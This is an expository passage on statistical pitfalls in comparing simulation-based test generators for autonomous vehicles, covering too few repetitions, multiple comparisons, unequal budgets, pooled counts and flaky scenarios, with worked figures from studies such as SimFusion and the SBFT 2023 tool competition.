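In the SimFusion study, one search in each of the three scenarios takes a total of 11.5 hours. Repeating this 30 times for each of the four methods would take 1,380 hours, or almost two months on one machine, compared with 276 hours for six repetitions.

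Liang and colleagues tried to detect differences with only four repetitions by using a paired *t*-test, which compares averages and assumes that the differences between paired runs follow a bell-shaped distribution. They checked this assumption and found no significant deviation, but a check on only four values rarely detects one. They also applied the signed-rank test, which does not need the assumption, and got a *p*-value of 0.125 in several cases. That is the lowest value the test can give with four pairs, so it could not have shown a significant difference at the 0.05 level. The unpaired rank-sum test could have shown one if every PtoP run had beaten every run of the other method.

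The published statistics also contain errors. For the city map, the comparison between PtoP and KING has a *p*-value of 0.035, which would be significant at the 0.05 level, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.2 to 6.7 percentage points. This interval includes zero, which means the difference is not significant at that level. For the small-town map, the interval is centred on a 0.7-point lead for KING, but PtoP leads by 2.1 points in the average violation rates.

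Making more comparisons also raises the chance of a false positive. Liang and colleagues compared their method's violation rate with those of three other methods on four maps, for a total of twelve tests. If none of the methods differed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5 percent level would be 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 percent. Eight of the twelve results were significant, which is too many to explain this way, but any one of them could be a false positive.

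### Equal budgets

A comparison is fair only if every method gets the same resources, which can be measured in several ways, such as running time or the number of candidates evaluated. In the cut-in scenario, each surrogate-assisted search ran for two and a half hours, but one evaluated 300 candidates and another evaluated 1,290 because it could skip many more simulations. Limiting every method to 300 candidates would have removed the advantage that the surrogate is meant to provide.

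The choice can even change the ranking. *SBFT Tool Competition 2023* (Biagiola, Peltomäki and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest between six tools that generate roads on which a simulated car leaves its lane. Each tool had three hours per run. The table shows averages over six runs for three of the tools, with BeamNG.tech's built-in driver controlling the car.

| Tool | Roads generated | Valid roads | Failures |
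|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | 278 | 96% | 43.3 |
| WOGAN | 736 | 54% | 22.8 |
| EvoMBT | 295 | 100% | 13.5 |

WOGAN found more failures than EvoMBT in the same time. If each tool had been limited to 295 roads and had found failures at the same rate, WOGAN would have found about 9, fewer than EvoMBT's 13.5. If only valid roads had counted towards the limit, WOGAN would have been ahead again with about 17. Since the organisers rejected invalid roads without simulating them, a limit on time or valid roads better reflects the resources a tester uses. Liang and colleagues largely avoided having the ranking depend on the type of limit, because their methods ran equally many scenarios in about the same time.

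Time spent before the search should count too. Collecting the training data for SimFusion's classifier took 7.4 hours for Autoware Mini, and the three-hour budget does not include this. Sorokin and colleagues report that SimFusion needed 44 seconds per failure without training time, and 62 seconds with training time spread over six searches. The surrogate-assisted search needed 99 seconds, including its own training.

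SimFusion's advantage depends on how often the tester can reuse the classifier. For a single search in the emergency-braking scenario, training and searching would take 10.4 hours and find about 247 failures. Searching only in the detailed simulator would find about 264 in the same time if it kept up its average rate. If the training is spread over six searches, each search takes about 4.2 hours, including about 1.2 hours of training. In that time, the detailed simulator alone would find about 107 failures, compared with SimFusion's 247.

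### Types found in one search and in all of them

Researchers sometimes report how many types of violation a method found across all repetitions. This total is usually higher than the number a tester can expect from one search. Suppose there are ten types and each search has a 50 percent chance of finding each of them. On average, one search finds five types, and five searches together find 10 × (1 − 0.5⁵), or about 9.7.

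Pooling can also reverse a comparison. Suppose one method finds the same six types in every search, while another finds a random four out of twelve each time. The first method is better for a tester who runs one search. After five searches, though, it has found only six types, while the second has found 12 × (1 − (2/3)⁵), or about 10.4, on average. Both figures are useful if the reader knows which one the researchers report and how many searches they pooled.

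LEADE's ten types are probably a total pooled over five runs, because Tian and colleagues give a lowest, highest and average value for the number of violating scenarios but only a single number for the types. The random variant's five or six types are comparable if they also come from five runs. Readers can't tell from these totals whether a typical LEADE run finds ten types or six, and they can't apply the rank-sum test to them.

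The tool competition shows how much the two counts can differ. Biagiola and colleagues described each failure by four features, such as the sharpest bend and how much the steering angle varied. They divided each feature's range into ten intervals, which gives a grid of 10,000 cells, and counted the cells that any tool reached in any run. A single run of the winning tool reached, on average, 8.5 percent of these cells for one driving system and 13.8 percent for the other.

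Adding up these shares over all tools and runs shows that, on average, only one or two of the 30 or more runs reached each cell. More repetitions would therefore almost certainly have added new cells, so the pooled total depends heavily on when the organisers stopped. But neighbouring cells may have the same cause, so a new cell need not mean a new fault.

Methods can also rank differently by the number of failures they find than by the variety of those failures. Sorokin and colleagues grouped similar failures into clusters. For emergency braking, the surrogate-assisted search found twice as many failures as the search in the detailed simulator, but it covered 11 percent of the clusters, while the search in the detailed simulator covered 60 percent. SimFusion covered 94 percent. The study gives one coverage figure per method, so it is unclear how much SimFusion's lead would vary if the whole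 set of searches were repeated.

### Errors that every repetition shares

Averaging over repetitions reduces the effect of chance, but not of an error that occurs in every search. For example, none of the 190 collisions that Huai and colleagues found with AV-Fuzzer revealed a fault in Apollo. Thirty repetitions would give a precise average number of such collisions. If another method found 20 collisions per search, all caused by faults in Apollo, the rank-sum test would still favour AV-Fuzzer, and more repetitions would only lower the *p*-value.

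Flaky scenarios cause a similar problem. In the earlier example of 100 scenarios with a true average gap of 3 metres, the smallest measured gap was around −0.5 metres, a collision. If a researcher repeats this search 30 times, the smallest gaps will still average around −0.5 metres, with a margin of error of only about 0.2 metres. This average is precise, but it is not the typical gap in the scenarios the search selected, which would usually end safely if they were run again.

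This error can favour one method over another. Suppose method A reports about 50 violations per search, all near misses that end in a collision only 5 percent of the time, as in the earlier example. Method B reports 20 violations that occur every time. A would report more violations than B in almost every pair of searches, however often the researchers repeated them. If they reran each reported violation once and kept only those that recurred, A would have two or three left and B would still have 20.

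In the SimFusion study, Sorokin and colleagues saw little flakiness in preliminary experiments and reran scenarios in the detailed simulator when outcomes were inconsistent. But researchers can notice an inconsistency only if they run a scenario more than once. A fairer comparison would rerun every reported violation the same number of times for each method, and then apply the rank-sum test to the number of violations from each search that recurred.
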